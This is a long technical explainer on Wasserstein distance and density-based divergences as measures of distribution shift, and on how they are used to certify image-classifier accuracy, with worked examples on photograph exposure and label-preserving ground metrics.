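# Wasserstein distance as a measure of distribution shift, and its use in certifying model accuracy

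## Background: accuracy, distribution shift and the cost of moving probability

The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If each distribution is a pile of earth with a total mass of one, the distance is the least work needed to turn the first pile into the second, where work is the amount of earth times how far it travels. Gaspard Monge posed the earth-moving problem in 1781. Leonid Kantorovich first defined the distance in 1939, in a work on production planning. Roland Dobrushin, who had learned of it from Leonid Vaserstein's papers on Markov processes, named it after Vaserstein in 1970.

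Wasserstein distance is useful in machine learning because people test a model on one distribution of data and then run it on another. If the two distributions are close in this distance, and small changes to the input rarely change the model's answers, then accuracy on the second distribution cannot be far below accuracy on the first. Researchers have made this idea precise in theorems that rest on a few definitions.

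### Accuracy belongs to a model and a distribution together

A classifier takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cup". Its accuracy depends on which photographs it meets. A *data distribution* P settles this: it is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where y is the correct label for x, and it fixes how often each kind of input turns up and with which label. The *zero-one loss* of a prediction is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. Its average over P is the error rate, and accuracy is what remains:

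accuracy under P = 1 − E[zero-one loss], for (x, y) drawn from P

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) defines accuracy slightly more generally, as the expectation of a function h(x, y) with values between 0 and 1. This allows partial credit, for instance when a model gets most of an object's outline right.

A test set is a finite sample from P, so the score on it only estimates the model's true accuracy, which is an expectation over P. For a large test set, the gap between the two is small. With 10,000 independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on averages) gives 95% confidence that the true accuracy is no more than about 1.2 percentage points below the score. This guarantee covers only accuracy on P and does not extend to data from a different distribution.

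### Photographs in a different light

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the source distribution P, on which a model was tested, and the target distribution Q, on which it is used. A change in lighting can cause such a shift. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) point out that bright overhead light casts strong shadows, low light hides detail, and a change from daylight to lamplight alters colours. They displayed 2,000 familiar test images on a screen in a dark room and photographed each one repeatedly, with the ceiling lamps on and off and the camera at many settings. The resulting 202,000 photographs varied the pixels of each image without changing its content.

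In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) photographed 100 table-top scenes of everyday objects (cups, ties, keyboards) at 1,000 lux, roughly an overcast day, and at 10 lux, roughly twilight, using many combinations of shutter speed, aperture and sensitivity. They then tested 23 image classifiers on the photographs. Only two had an average accuracy comparable to their score on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. The others lost between 10 and 50%. These averages cover both light levels and many settings that no photographer would choose, so the losses cannot all be attributed to dim light. On the well-exposed pictures, eight of the ten best models matched or beat their ImageNet scores. The losses came from over-exposure and, more severely, from under-exposure.

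*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines *covariate shift* as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the probability of each label given the input unchanged. For example, a cup looks different at twilight but is still a cup. The survey distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift, in which the relationship between input and label changes. Kumar and colleagues describe covariate shift as movement, in which a pair (x, y) in the source becomes (x̃, y) in the target, with a new input and the old label. This makes it possible to ask how far the inputs moved.

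### Couplings, and a distance worked out by hand

The *support* of a distribution is the smallest closed set that carries all of its probability. If every target photograph is darker than every source photograph, the two supports have no point in common, and measures built from ratios of densities break down or reach their maximum value. A transport distance can still compare the two distributions. It requires a *ground metric* d, which gives the cost of moving one unit of probability from one data point to another, and a plan for which probability goes where.

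*Coupling and Applications* (2010) explains such a plan as a shipping problem. Each place i has an amount pᵢ of goods, and an amount qⱼ must be delivered to each place j. A plan lists the amount πᵢⱼ to send from i to j. It is valid if the shipments out of each place i add up to pᵢ and the shipments into each place j add up to qⱼ. Its cost is the sum of πᵢⱼ × dᵢⱼ over all pairs of places. With probability in place of goods, a valid plan is a *coupling*: a joint distribution over pairs of source and target points whose two marginals are P and Q. At least one coupling always exists, because one can spread the mass from every source point over the whole target in proportion to Q, though this usually costs more than necessary. The Wasserstein distance W1 is the minimum cost over all couplings.

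A small example shows the choice at work. Photographers count light in stops, and a picture that is one stop under-exposed has received half the light it should have. Put photographs on a line according to how many stops under-exposed they are, and let the ground metric be the distance along the line. In the source, half the probability sits at 0 and half at 3. In the target, half sits at 1 and half at 5. Four moves are possible, and here are two ways of using them:

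| Move | Distance | Mass moved, coupling A | Mass moved, coupling B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 to 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 to 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 to 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total cost | | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Coupling A moves the piles without crossing them and has a transport cost of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. Coupling B crosses them and has a transport cost of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5. Both couplings are valid because they produce the same target distribution, but the Wasserstein distance uses only the lower cost.

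Every other coupling is a mixture of these two. If t is the mass that goes from 0 to 1, the marginals determine the other three entries, and the total cost is 3.5 − 4t. Since t cannot exceed 0.5, the minimum cost is W1 = 1.5. The means also give this lower bound, because the average position rises from 1.5 in the source to 3 in the target, so any plan must move the mass at least 1.5 on average. Peyré (2025) proves in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* that the distance between the means of any two distributions never exceeds their Wasserstein distance.

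The principle is the same for millions of photographs as for two piles, but the minimum is much harder to compute. *Measures of Dependence based on Wasserstein distances* (2025) calls a coupling that attains the minimum an *optimal coupling* and notes that one always exists.

### From the average move to the longest one

W1 averages the distances as they are. Raising each distance to a power p before averaging, and taking the p-th root afterwards, gives long moves more weight. For any p from 1 upwards (but finite),

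Wp(P, Q) = ( min over couplings of E[ d(z, z′)^p ] )^(1/p)

where z is a source point and z′ the target point to which the coupling sends it. As p grows, the longest move dominates the average. At the end of the scale stands W-infinity, the smallest value, over all couplings, of the largest distance that any mass travels (moves with zero probability do not count). In the example, coupling A remains the best for every p. It gives W1 = 1.5, W2 = √2.5, or about 1.58, and W-infinity = 2. The order is no accident. For any pair of distributions Wp can only rise or stay level as p rises, a standard fact that Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, puts to work in bounding the worst-case loss of neural networks.

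If the ground metric is an ordinary distance, Wp behaves like one too. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, it is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality, because chaining a plan from P to Q with a plan from Q to R gives a plan from P to R. So if a camera's pictures drift by 0.2 stops between June and September and by another 0.3 between September and December, the drift over the half year is at most 0.5 stops. Some useful ground metrics are not ordinary distances. Chu's definition requires only that the ground metric be non-negative and allows infinite values, so a metric can assign an infinite value to changing a label.

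### What a certificate claims

Suppose a classifier scores 90% on well-lit photographs. An engineer worried about its accuracy at dusk can collect dim photographs and score it again, but the new score describes only that collection, and the classifier may do worse on the next. A *certificate* is a proven lower bound on accuracy for every distribution in a stated set, including those nobody has sampled. (For a general loss, it is an upper bound on the loss.) The set is usually a *Wasserstein ball*, which contains all distributions within a stated Wasserstein distance (the radius) of a reference distribution.

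Suppose, with invented figures, that a certificate guarantees this classifier at least 75% accuracy within a W1 radius of 0.5 stops. The guarantee covers a target distribution in which every photograph is half a stop darker. It also covers one in which half the photographs are a full stop darker and the rest unchanged, and one in which a tenth are five stops darker, even if an adversary picks which tenth. Actual accuracy under most of these shifts may be far better than 75%, since the bound has to hold for the least favourable distribution within the radius. Searching for bad shifts within the radius can only put an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy, and a search that finds none doesn't prove that none exist. Kumar and colleagues give this as a reason for wanting proofs, because defences that withstood the attacks of their day have often failed against newer ones.

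A certificate needs three inputs. One is the reference accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the distribution at the centre of the ball. It is estimated from a test set, so it has the sampling error described above. Some authors, including Chu, centre the ball on the finite sample itself, so the radius has to cover both the shift and the gap between the sample and the source distribution.

The ground metric determines which changes count as small. Kumar and colleagues observe that a visible change of colour is very large in pixel-by-pixel Euclidean distance, although a person would hardly call the result a different picture. The same change may be small if it is measured in stops or a similar parameter. A radius of 0.5 therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the metric, and two certificates with the same radius but different metrics are not comparable.

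Finally, the guarantee requires a radius, which can't be derived from the mathematics alone. A theorem can give a guarantee for any target distribution within 0.5 of the source, but whether next winter's photographs are that close is an empirical question. If they aren't, the guarantee no longer applies, and there is no warning that it has failed.

The choice of p also matters, because a limit on the average move and a limit on every move describe different threats. Work on adversarial robustness, which studies attackers who alter inputs slightly to cause errors, usually lets the attacker change each input by at most a fixed amount. This is the W-infinity case. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) proves that such an attacker does exactly as much harm as one who may shift the whole distribution within a W-infinity ball of that radius. A W1 ball limits only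 the average change, so a few inputs can change a lot if the others stay nearly still. If one photograph in a hundred darkens by five stops and the rest do not change, W1 is at most 0.05, while W-infinity can be as high as 5. Kumar and colleagues prefer the average for natural shifts, arguing that light and weather change some pictures much more than others, so no fixed limit per picture is sensible. However, limiting only the average allows a stronger attacker. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) explains that this attacker can make very small changes to images already close to the decision boundary, where they are enough to cause a mistake, and larger changes to images farther away. At equal radius the W1 ball contains the whole W-infinity ball, so a W1 certificate also holds against an attacker with a fixed limit per input, but a W-infinity certificate gives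 no guarantee against an attacker limited only on average.

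## Why transport distances stay informative when supports do not overlap

A certificate could use a ball defined by a measure of difference other than Wasserstein distance. Most of the common alternatives compare how probable each outcome, such as a particular photograph, is under P and under Q. This works well when P and Q share most of their outcomes. When they share none, each of these measures takes a fixed value, regardless of the size of the shift.

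### Four measures that compare densities

Write p and q for the densities of P and Q, or for their probabilities if the outcomes are discrete. An *f-divergence* takes the ratio p/q at each point, applies a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and averages the result over Q:

D(P, Q) = Σ q(z) × f( p(z) / q(z) )

For continuous distributions an integral replaces the sum. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, list the choices of f that give the standard measures: |r − 1|/2 gives total variation, r log r gives Kullback-Leibler divergence, and (√r − 1)² gives the squared Hellinger distance up to a constant factor. Jensen-Shannon divergence belongs to the same family. Written out, the four are:

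- *Total variation*: TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |p − q|. It is also the largest gap between P(A) and Q(A) over all events A, and it runs from 0 to 1.
- *Kullback-Leibler divergence*: KL(P‖Q) = Σ p log(p/q). It runs from 0 to infinity, and swapping P and Q changes its value.
- *Jensen-Shannon divergence*: JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M is the equal mixture of P and Q. It runs from 0 to log 2.
- *Hellinger distance*: H(P, Q) = √(1 − Σ √(pq)). It runs from 0 to 1.

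When P and Q have disjoint supports, one of the two densities is zero at every point in either support, so the ratio p/q is either zero or infinite. The support of P has probability 1 under P and 0 under Q, so the total variation distance is 1. In the Kullback-Leibler sum, every term with p > 0 has q = 0 in the denominator, so the sum is infinite. For Jensen-Shannon, the mixture M has density p/2 on the support of P, so the ratio of p to the mixture density is 2 there and KL(P‖M) = log 2. The same holds for Q, so the average is log 2. For Hellinger, the product pq is zero everywhere, so H = 1.

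None of these calculations uses the distance between the supports. In the earlier example, where photographs at 0 and 3 stops became photographs at 1 and 5 stops, W1 was 1.5 and total variation was 1. If the target photographs were at 0.01 and 3.01 stops instead, W1 would fall to 0.01, but total variation would still be 1. An f-divergence doesn't change if we shuffle the points of both distributions in the same way, because the sum contains the same pairs of p and q in a different order.

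### Two parallel lines

The standard illustration comes from work on generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by reducing a measure of the difference between their output and real data. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks*, wanted a measure that shrinks steadily as the output improves. They took two vertical line segments of length 1 in the plane. P is uniform on the segment at horizontal position 0, and Q is uniform on the segment at horizontal position t.

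Sliding every point of P sideways turns it into Q at a cost of |t|. No coupling can cost less, because every point on one segment is at least |t| away from every point on the other. So W1 = |t|, while the density-based measures jump as soon as the segments separate:

| Measure | t = 0 | t = 0.001 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Kullback-Leibler, either direction | 0 | infinite | infinite |
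| Jensen-Shannon | 0 | log 2 | log 2 |
| Hellinger | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| W1 | 0 | 0.001 | 1 |

When the supports of two distributions do not overlap, their total variation distance is at its maximum regardless of the gap between them, so it provides no gradient for training. It also can't be used in certification to distinguish a gap of 0.001 from a gap of 1, because any total variation ball around the source distribution that contains the nearer target contains every distribution.

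Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the Jensen-Shannon divergence also stays at its maximum when the supports meet only in a set of probability zero, as two crossing lines do. *Deconstructing Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Jiao and Tse, 2019) plots this case for two Gaussian distributions on crossing lines. Jensen-Shannon is zero when the angle between the lines is zero and at its maximum for every other angle, whereas W2 varies continuously with the angle. Images may well behave like this, because natural pictures probably fill only a thin surface inside the space of all possible pixel values, and two thin surfaces are unlikely to share more than a negligible part. Adding random noise to both distributions restores the overlap, and if the noise is smooth enough, W1 then bounds the total variation between the noisy distributions (*Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*,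 2018).

### Small total variation forces small W1, but not the reverse

Gibbs and Su give a second form of total variation that makes the two distances easy to compare. It is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the source point and the target point differ. The best coupling for this purpose leaves a share 1 − TV of the mass where it is and moves the rest. If the space is bounded, with diameter D, the rest travels no farther than D, and therefore

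W1 ≤ D × TV

If 2% of the photographs change and no change can exceed 5 stops, W1 is at most 0.1. No general bound holds in the other direction, because in the parallel lines example W1 can be arbitrarily small while total variation is 1. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly prove that, for sequences of distributions on a compact space, convergence in Kullback-Leibler divergence implies convergence in total variation, which implies convergence in W1.

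A small total variation distance guarantees a small W1 only if the space is bounded. Gibbs and Su repeat a counterexample in which a distribution has a share 1 − 1/n of its mass at 0 and the remaining 1/n at position n. As n grows, its total variation distance from a distribution with all its mass at 0 goes to 0, but W1 stays at 1 because the share 1/n has to move a distance n. Pixel distances are bounded because pixel values have a fixed range, but a scale in stops has no natural upper limit.

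The reverse bound does hold on a finite set, such as the set of digital photographs. If distinct points are at least s apart, every unit of mass that moves travels at least s, so W1 ≥ s × TV. But this bound is too weak to be useful here. With 256 levels per pixel, scaled from 0 to 1, s is 1/255, so the inequality restricts total variation only when W1 is below about 0.004.

Total variation is a demanding measure, but it limits how much any model's accuracy can change. "The model answers correctly" is an event, so accuracy under P and accuracy under Q differ by at most TV(P, Q). A model with 90% accuracy therefore keeps at least 85% if the total variation is 0.05. W1 alone gives no such guarantee. In the example of the parallel segments, where W1 is 0.001, a classifier could be right at every point of the first segment and wrong at every point of the second, so its accuracy would drop from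 100% to zero. A Wasserstein certificate therefore always needs some knowledge of how the model behaves near the data.

### What each ball contains

*Distributionally robust optimization* is the study of decisions that do best under the worst distribution in a stated set. According to Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann's survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), researchers first used sets of distributions with a given mean, variance or other moments. Very different distributions can have the same moments, so these sets always included implausible members. Later researchers used balls around a reference distribution, usually the *empirical distribution*, which gives each of n data points probability 1/n.

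If P is an empirical distribution, the ball of all Q with KL(Q‖P) at most r contains only reweightings of the data points, because any probability on an unseen point would make the divergence infinite. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, add that the reversed divergence, KL(P‖Q), has almost the opposite fault. Its ball lets a limited amount of probability move to any set, and the amount depends on the radius, not on how extreme the set is. Moving a share m of each data point's probability to unseen points gives a divergence of −log(1 − m), so a radius of 0.1 allows 9.5% of the probability to go anywhere.

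Even the reversed ball excludes the true distribution if that distribution has a density, no matter how much data the engineer collects. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) observes that every distribution in the ball must give positive probability to each training example. A distribution with a density cannot do this, because it gives each single point probability zero. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) states the general rule for an f-divergence ball around a sample. The ball contains no continuous distribution if its radius is below f(0) plus the limit of f(r)/r for large r, and it contains every distribution once its radius reaches that threshold. The divergence also equals this threshold when two distributions have disjoint supports.

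A total variation or Hellinger ball around a distribution P includes distributions in which some of P's mass has moved arbitrarily far. For the Hellinger distance, an appendix to *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022), by Weber, Li and colleagues, shows that if new data with no overlap replaces a share m of P, then H² = 1 − √(1 − m). Solving for m gives the Hellinger entry in the table below. The table compares balls around a finite sample, with radii small enough that the f-divergence balls do not contain every distribution.

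| Ball | Mass that can land on a new point at distance L | Contains a slight shift of every data point? |
|---|---|---|
| KL(Q‖P) ≤ r | none | no |
| KL(P‖Q) ≤ r | 1 − e^(−r), for any L | no |
| TV ≤ r | r, for any L | no |
| H ≤ ρ | 1 − (1 − ρ²)², for any L | no |
| W1 ≤ ε | at most ε/L | yes, by up to ε |

Only the last ball puts a price on distance: the farther mass travels, the less of it can go.

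Gao and Kleywegt use a photograph to show what happens when a divergence ignores the distance between grey levels. A poor device records the photograph with too little contrast, making the blacks greyer and the whites duller. The reference distribution is the histogram of the recorded picture, which gives the share of its pixels at each of 256 grey levels. They compared it with the histogram of the true picture and with that of a third picture, so dark that hardly any detail is visible. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 5.05 for the true picture and 2.33 for the dark one, so a ball large enough to include the true picture must also include the dark one, and a worst-case plan has to allow for it. W1 reverses the order, with 30.7 for the true picture and 84.0 for the dark one, measured in grey levels moved per pixel on average. The device had moved pixels to neighbouring levels, but the Kullback-Leibler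 divergence compares the histograms level by level and treats such a move the same as one across the whole scale.

### A certificate from the Hellinger distance

The insensitivity to distance has a practical advantage: a certificate based on densities can ignore the inside of the model. Weber and colleagues built one that needs only a bounded loss. The model may be a black box of any size, and the loss may be the zero-one loss, which many other methods cannot handle because it jumps. In the general form, the bound depends on the average of the loss under P, its variance, its maximum and the radius ρ. For the zero-one loss, with error rate e under P, every Q within Hellinger distance ρ has an error rate of at most

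e + 2(1 − ρ²) √(ρ²(2 − ρ²)) √(e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e)

provided that ρ² ≤ 1 − √e. With a finite test set, Weber and colleagues replace the average and the variance by confidence bounds, and their published certificates hold with 99% probability. They don't centre the ball on the sample itself, because every continuous distribution is at Hellinger distance 1 from it.

Their proof treats √p and √q as vectors of length 1, whose inner product is 1 − H², and uses the fact that a matrix of inner products cannot have a negative determinant. For the zero-one loss there is a shorter route. Split the points into those the model gets wrong and those it gets right, and apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to each part of the sum Σ √(pq). With e′ for the error rate under Q, this gives

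1 − H² ≤ √(e e′) + √((1 − e)(1 − e′))

and the largest e′ that satisfies it for H = ρ is the bound above. For a model with 90% accuracy under P, the formula gives these values:

| Hellinger radius ρ | Certified accuracy | Share of the data that new data could replace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.2 | 67.6% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 53.6% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 25.2% | 43.8% |
| 0.827 | 0% | 90% |

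The certified accuracy falls faster than one would expect from the last column. At ρ = 0.2, replacing 7.8% of the data with photographs that the model always gets wrong would lower accuracy to 83%. Reweighting the existing photographs can lower it further at the same distance. If the photographs that the model already gets wrong rise from 10% to 32.4% of the total, accuracy drops to 67.6%, exactly the certified value. So for a model that makes some mistakes on P, the bound is the true worst case over the ball, and reweighting can reach it without any new photographs.

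Weber and colleagues computed certificates for EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, on ImageNet, which they describe as the first non-vacuous guarantees of this kind at that scale. They also tested the bound on handwritten digits in two colours. In the source, the digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red, and the classifier learned to rely on colour. It failed on the target, where the colours were swapped. The source and target share no points, but a mixture of them overlaps with the source. If a fifth of the digits have swapped colours, the Hellinger distance from the source is 0.325, and the formula guarantees 80% accuracy for a model that is perfect on the source. That is the accuracy the model would have if it failed on every recoloured digit. If all the digits have swapped colours, the distance is 1 and the guaranteed accuracy is zero.

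The guaranteed accuracy is zero however well the model performs on the shifted data. Disjoint supports give ρ = 1, which is outside the permitted range for any model with a non-zero error rate, and the bound on the error already reaches 100% at the edge of that range. A classifier that loses no accuracy when every photograph becomes slightly darker would still get no guarantee if none of the darker photographs could have come from the original distribution.

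When the distributions do overlap, the Hellinger certificate can beat Wasserstein certificates. Weber and colleagues compared it with two of them, using small neural networks and a pair of two-dimensional Gaussian classes that they shifted sideways. The Wasserstein bounds loosened as the networks grew, while the Hellinger bound hardly changed. The comparison is fair for overlapping distributions, but a Gaussian has positive density everywhere, so the supports overlap completely at every shift and the experiment could not have shown the case where the Hellinger certificate fails.

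### Do real shifts have disjoint supports?

Many real distribution shifts are changes in the proportions of familiar kinds of data. In December, a shop's camera may photograph more cups and fewer ties, or take more of its pictures after dark, without taking any new kind of picture. Kumar and colleagues reject divergence measures because they say out-of-distribution shifts "by definition have non-overlapping support", but no usual definition of distribution shift requires this. Weber and colleagues treat the case in which the class proportions change but the distribution of pictures within each class does not. The Hellinger distance between the two data distributions then equals the Hellinger distance between the two lists of class proportions, which is simple to calculate.

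The same formula works for any groups whose contents stay fixed. In an invented example, half the source photographs are well lit and half are 3 stops under-exposed. The model is right on 98% of the first group and 82% of the second, or 90% overall. In winter the mix changes to 20% well lit and 80% under-exposed. The total variation distance is 0.3, which guarantees an accuracy of at least 60%. The Hellinger distance is about 0.23, which guarantees at least 64%. Someone who knows the groups can skip the certificates and reweight the two accuracies by the winter mix, which gives 85.2%.

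W1 describes this shift badly. Three tenths of the mass must travel 3 stops, so W1 = 0.9, even though no picture has changed. A ball of radius 0.9 also contains the distribution in which every photograph is 0.9 stops darker, including some at 3.9 stops that the camera will never take, and a certificate over that ball must cover them. An f-divergence ball, such as the Hellinger ball, suits this problem better, but it also contains much more than changes of proportion. That is partly why Weber and colleagues found a clear gap between the certified error and the measured one in their tests with 100,000 random class mixtures. The gap also arose partly because random mixtures rarely hit the worst case.

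An f-divergence can become useless long before the supports separate, so Kumar and colleagues have a stronger case than their wording suggests. Suppose the 3,072 values of a small colour image (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) vary independently as Gaussians, and each is shifted by a tenth of its standard deviation. For a single value, the Hellinger distance H between the old and new distributions is only about 0.035. But Gibbs and Su note that 1 − H² multiplies over independent components, and over 3,072 of them it falls to about 0.02, which makes H about 0.99. The 90% model from the table then has no guarantee left, even though the supports coincide completely. Real pixels are far from independent, so the exact figure means little, but small changes to many values at once tend to push these measures towards their maximum.

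Some shifts are large under both total variation and Wasserstein distance. Zhu and colleagues consider data in which 99% of the points have moved slightly off a line and 1% are outliers very far away. The small movements put total variation near its maximum, and the outliers make the Wasserstein distance huge. Covering such a shift requires a set of distributions that allows points to be both moved and reweighted.

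### The answer depends on the ground metric

A transport distance can be finite without being meaningful. Pixel-by-pixel Euclidean distance, for example, exaggerates harmless changes of colour and can understate harmful changes. In a 32-by-32 colour image with values between 0 and 1, brightening every value by 0.1 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 5.5. Turning a black patch of 3 by 3 pixels white moves it only about 5.2, although the patch may cover the detail that distinguishes one class from another. A W1 radius in pixel distance that is large enough to cover the harmless brightening therefore also covers the potentially damaging patch.

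The usual reply is that one can choose a better metric. Gao and Kleywegt use the difference between grey levels because it reflects how similar two greys look, and sometimes how likely a device is to record one in place of the other. The cost need not be symmetric, so an engineer who expects pictures to darken can assign a higher cost to brightening. f-divergences do not entirely avoid the choice either. If the ground metric is 1 for any two different points, then W1 is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the source and target points differ, which is total variation. Using total variation therefore treats every change to a picture, however slight, as equally large.

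A poorly chosen metric can make W1 uninformative, though. If the metric ignores a difference, moving mass across that difference adds nothing to W1. The scale in stops, applied to whole photographs, puts a cup and a tie with the same exposure at distance zero, so a certificate on that scale would have to hold even when one is swapped for the other. A metric can also be too strict. Kumar and colleagues measure a colour change by the size of the transformation that produces it, and set the distance to infinity when no transformation in the chosen family connects the two images. If the target photographs also contain a little fresh sensor noise, no such transformation exists, and W1 becomes infinite, as the Kullback-Leibler divergence does.

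## A ground metric that forbids label changes

Each data point is a pair of an input and its correct label, so a ground metric has to price a change of label as well as a change of input. Kumar and colleagues make the price of a label change infinite. If dX is a distance between inputs, their metric is

d((x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂)) = dX(x₁, x₂) if y₁ = y₂, and ∞ if y₁ ≠ y₂

Under this *label-preserving metric*, a photograph labelled "cup" is a finite distance from a darker photograph with the same label, but infinitely far from any photograph labelled "tie". The scale in stops alone put a cup and a tie with the same exposure at distance zero. The new metric separates them, but it still puts two cups with the same exposure at distance zero. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same metric, with ordinary norms as the input distance, to study how far an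 attacker can lower a classifier's accuracy.

### Finite cost means no label changes

Kumar and colleagues prove that, under this metric, a coupling with finite average cost changes labels with probability zero. Suppose the average cost is at most ε, and let m be the probability that a source point and its target point have different labels. For any positive number L, every pair with different labels has a cost greater than L, and no pair has a negative cost, so the average cost is at least m × L. Therefore m ≤ ε/L for every L, however large, so m = 0.

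It follows that the transport problem splits by class. Let wᵢ be the share of class i in the source and vᵢ its share in the target, and let Pᵢ and Qᵢ be the distributions of inputs within that class. A coupling with finite cost sends all the mass of class i to class i, and no other mass arrives there, so wᵢ = vᵢ for every class. The part of the coupling that carries class i, divided by wᵢ, is then a coupling of Pᵢ and Qᵢ. Since the plan for one class places no constraint on the plan for another, we can minimize each separately, which gives

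W1(P, Q) = Σ wᵢ × W1(Pᵢ, Qᵢ)

when the class proportions agree, and infinity when they don't. For other finite values of p, the p-th powers of the within-class distances average in the same way. W-infinity is the largest within-class distance.

For example, suppose 70% of the photographs show cups and 30% show ties. If every cup darkens by 0.2 stops and every tie by 1 stop, then W1 = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44, and W-infinity = 1. *Wasserstein Geodesic Generator for Conditional Distributions* (2023) uses an average of the same form to train a model that generates samples for a given label. That paper takes the average as a definition, while here it follows from a ground metric that puts examples with different labels infinitely far apart.

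### Two classes trade places

In the source distribution, half the mass is at input 0 with label 0, and half is at input 1 with label 1. The target distribution has the same inputs with the labels swapped. A classifier that predicts 0 below the midpoint and 1 above it is right on every source example and wrong on every target example.

If we ignore the labels, the two distributions are identical and their distance is 0. A certificate that used this distance could not guarantee any accuracy for such a classifier, even at radius zero. With the label-preserving metric, the probability mass of each class has to move from one input to the other, so W1 = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.

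Now suppose the ground metric adds a finite penalty κ to the input distance when the label changes. Mass can either move to the other input and keep its label, a distance of 1, or stay where it is and change its label, a distance of κ. If a share t of the mass moves to the other input and the rest changes its label, the average distance is t + (1 − t)κ. This is smallest at t = 0 or t = 1, so the Wasserstein distance is min(1, κ). With κ = 0.2, a target on which the classifier fails completely is only 0.2 away from the source.

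### Changed class frequencies

If both classes stay where they are in the source but their proportions change from 50/50 to 60/40, a tenth of the mass has to move from label 1 to label 0, so the label-preserving distance is infinite. It would be infinite even at 50.1/49.9, although the classifier is still right every time.

This makes the metric awkward to use with finite samples. If half of all photographs show cups, two independent samples of 1,000 photographs contain exactly the same number of cups only about 1.8% of the time. Otherwise the distance between them is infinite, even though they come from the same source. Le and colleagues centre their ball on a finite sample, so the ball cannot contain the source distribution, whatever its radius, unless the class frequencies in the sample exactly match those of the source.

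The published version of *Provable Robustness Against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by centring the ball on the source distribution itself. It uses the sample only to estimate accuracy on that distribution. Someone who wants to measure a distance from samples can compute it within each class and weight the results by the known class shares.

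If the target's class frequencies are known, one can reweight the source to match them, as with the winter mix of well-lit and dark photographs, and measure the distance from the reweighted source. The certificate then has to cover only the movement of inputs within each class. If the frequencies are unknown, the ball itself has to allow reweighting, as it does in some later constructions.

### The difference from covariate shift

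Kumar and colleagues use "covariate shift" for shifts that move inputs with their labels attached. The term usually refers to a different condition, in which the probability of each label *given the input* stays fixed.

A finite label-preserving distance doesn't imply a covariate shift in the usual sense, or vice versa. The swap has a finite label-preserving distance, but it isn't a covariate shift, because the probability of label 0 at input 0 falls from 1 to 0. The change from 50/50 to 60/40 is a covariate shift, since each input keeps its label and only the frequency of the inputs changes, but its label-preserving distance is infinite.

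Label-preserving transport can also bring two classes to the same input. If both classes in the example move to input 0.5, each travels half a unit, so W1 = 0.5. Half the examples at that input now have label 0 and half have label 1, so no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy on this target. Similarly, under-exposing photographs of a cup and a tie until every pixel is black makes the two pictures identical.

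This limits the accuracy that can be certified for any model. In the example, moving a share 2ε of each class to the midpoint produces a target at Wasserstein distance ε from the source. Any classifier must misclassify half of the merged examples, so its accuracy on that target is at most 1 − ε. For a radius of 0.2, the limit is 80%.

An image keeps its label even when it no longer shows the labelled object. If someone retouches a photograph of a cup until it looks exactly like a tie, the coupling keeps the label "cup", and a model that answers "tie" counts as wrong. A ball with a large enough radius contains such cases, which can make the certificate pessimistic. The certificate remains valid, because covering extra distributions can only lower the guaranteed accuracy.

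### Why certificates still use the restriction

The metric excludes two common kinds of shift, changes in class frequency and changes in labelling. Suppose a shop used to file bow ties under "tie" and now files them under "accessory". The images are the same, but some mass has moved from one label to another, so the distance is infinite. If relabelling leaves the class frequencies unchanged, the distance can be finite, as in the swap, but it then measures how far images would have to move between the regions that the classes occupy, even though no image has changed.

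These exclusions are worth accepting because label changes would dominate the worst case if the ground metric assigned them a small distance. If changing a label moves an example a distance κ, a W1 ball of radius ε includes distributions in which a share ε/κ of the examples have new labels and no image has changed. The adversary would relabel examples that the model gets right, turning each into an error. A model with accuracy a could therefore never have a certified accuracy above a − ε/κ (or zero, if that is negative).

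If the ball contains only changes of brightness, a model that is 90% accurate and whose answers never change with brightness stays 90% accurate at every radius. If the ball also allows label changes, each counted as a distance of one stop, a radius of 0.5 stops lowers the guaranteed accuracy to at most 40%. This drop results from the distance assigned to label changes and is unrelated to how well the model performs in poor light.

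The lemma also simplifies proofs. When both points in a pair have the same label, the same answer is correct at both, so the proof only has to limit how much the model's correctness can change between the two inputs. Kumar and colleagues' accuracy theorem for models with noisy inputs relies on this step.

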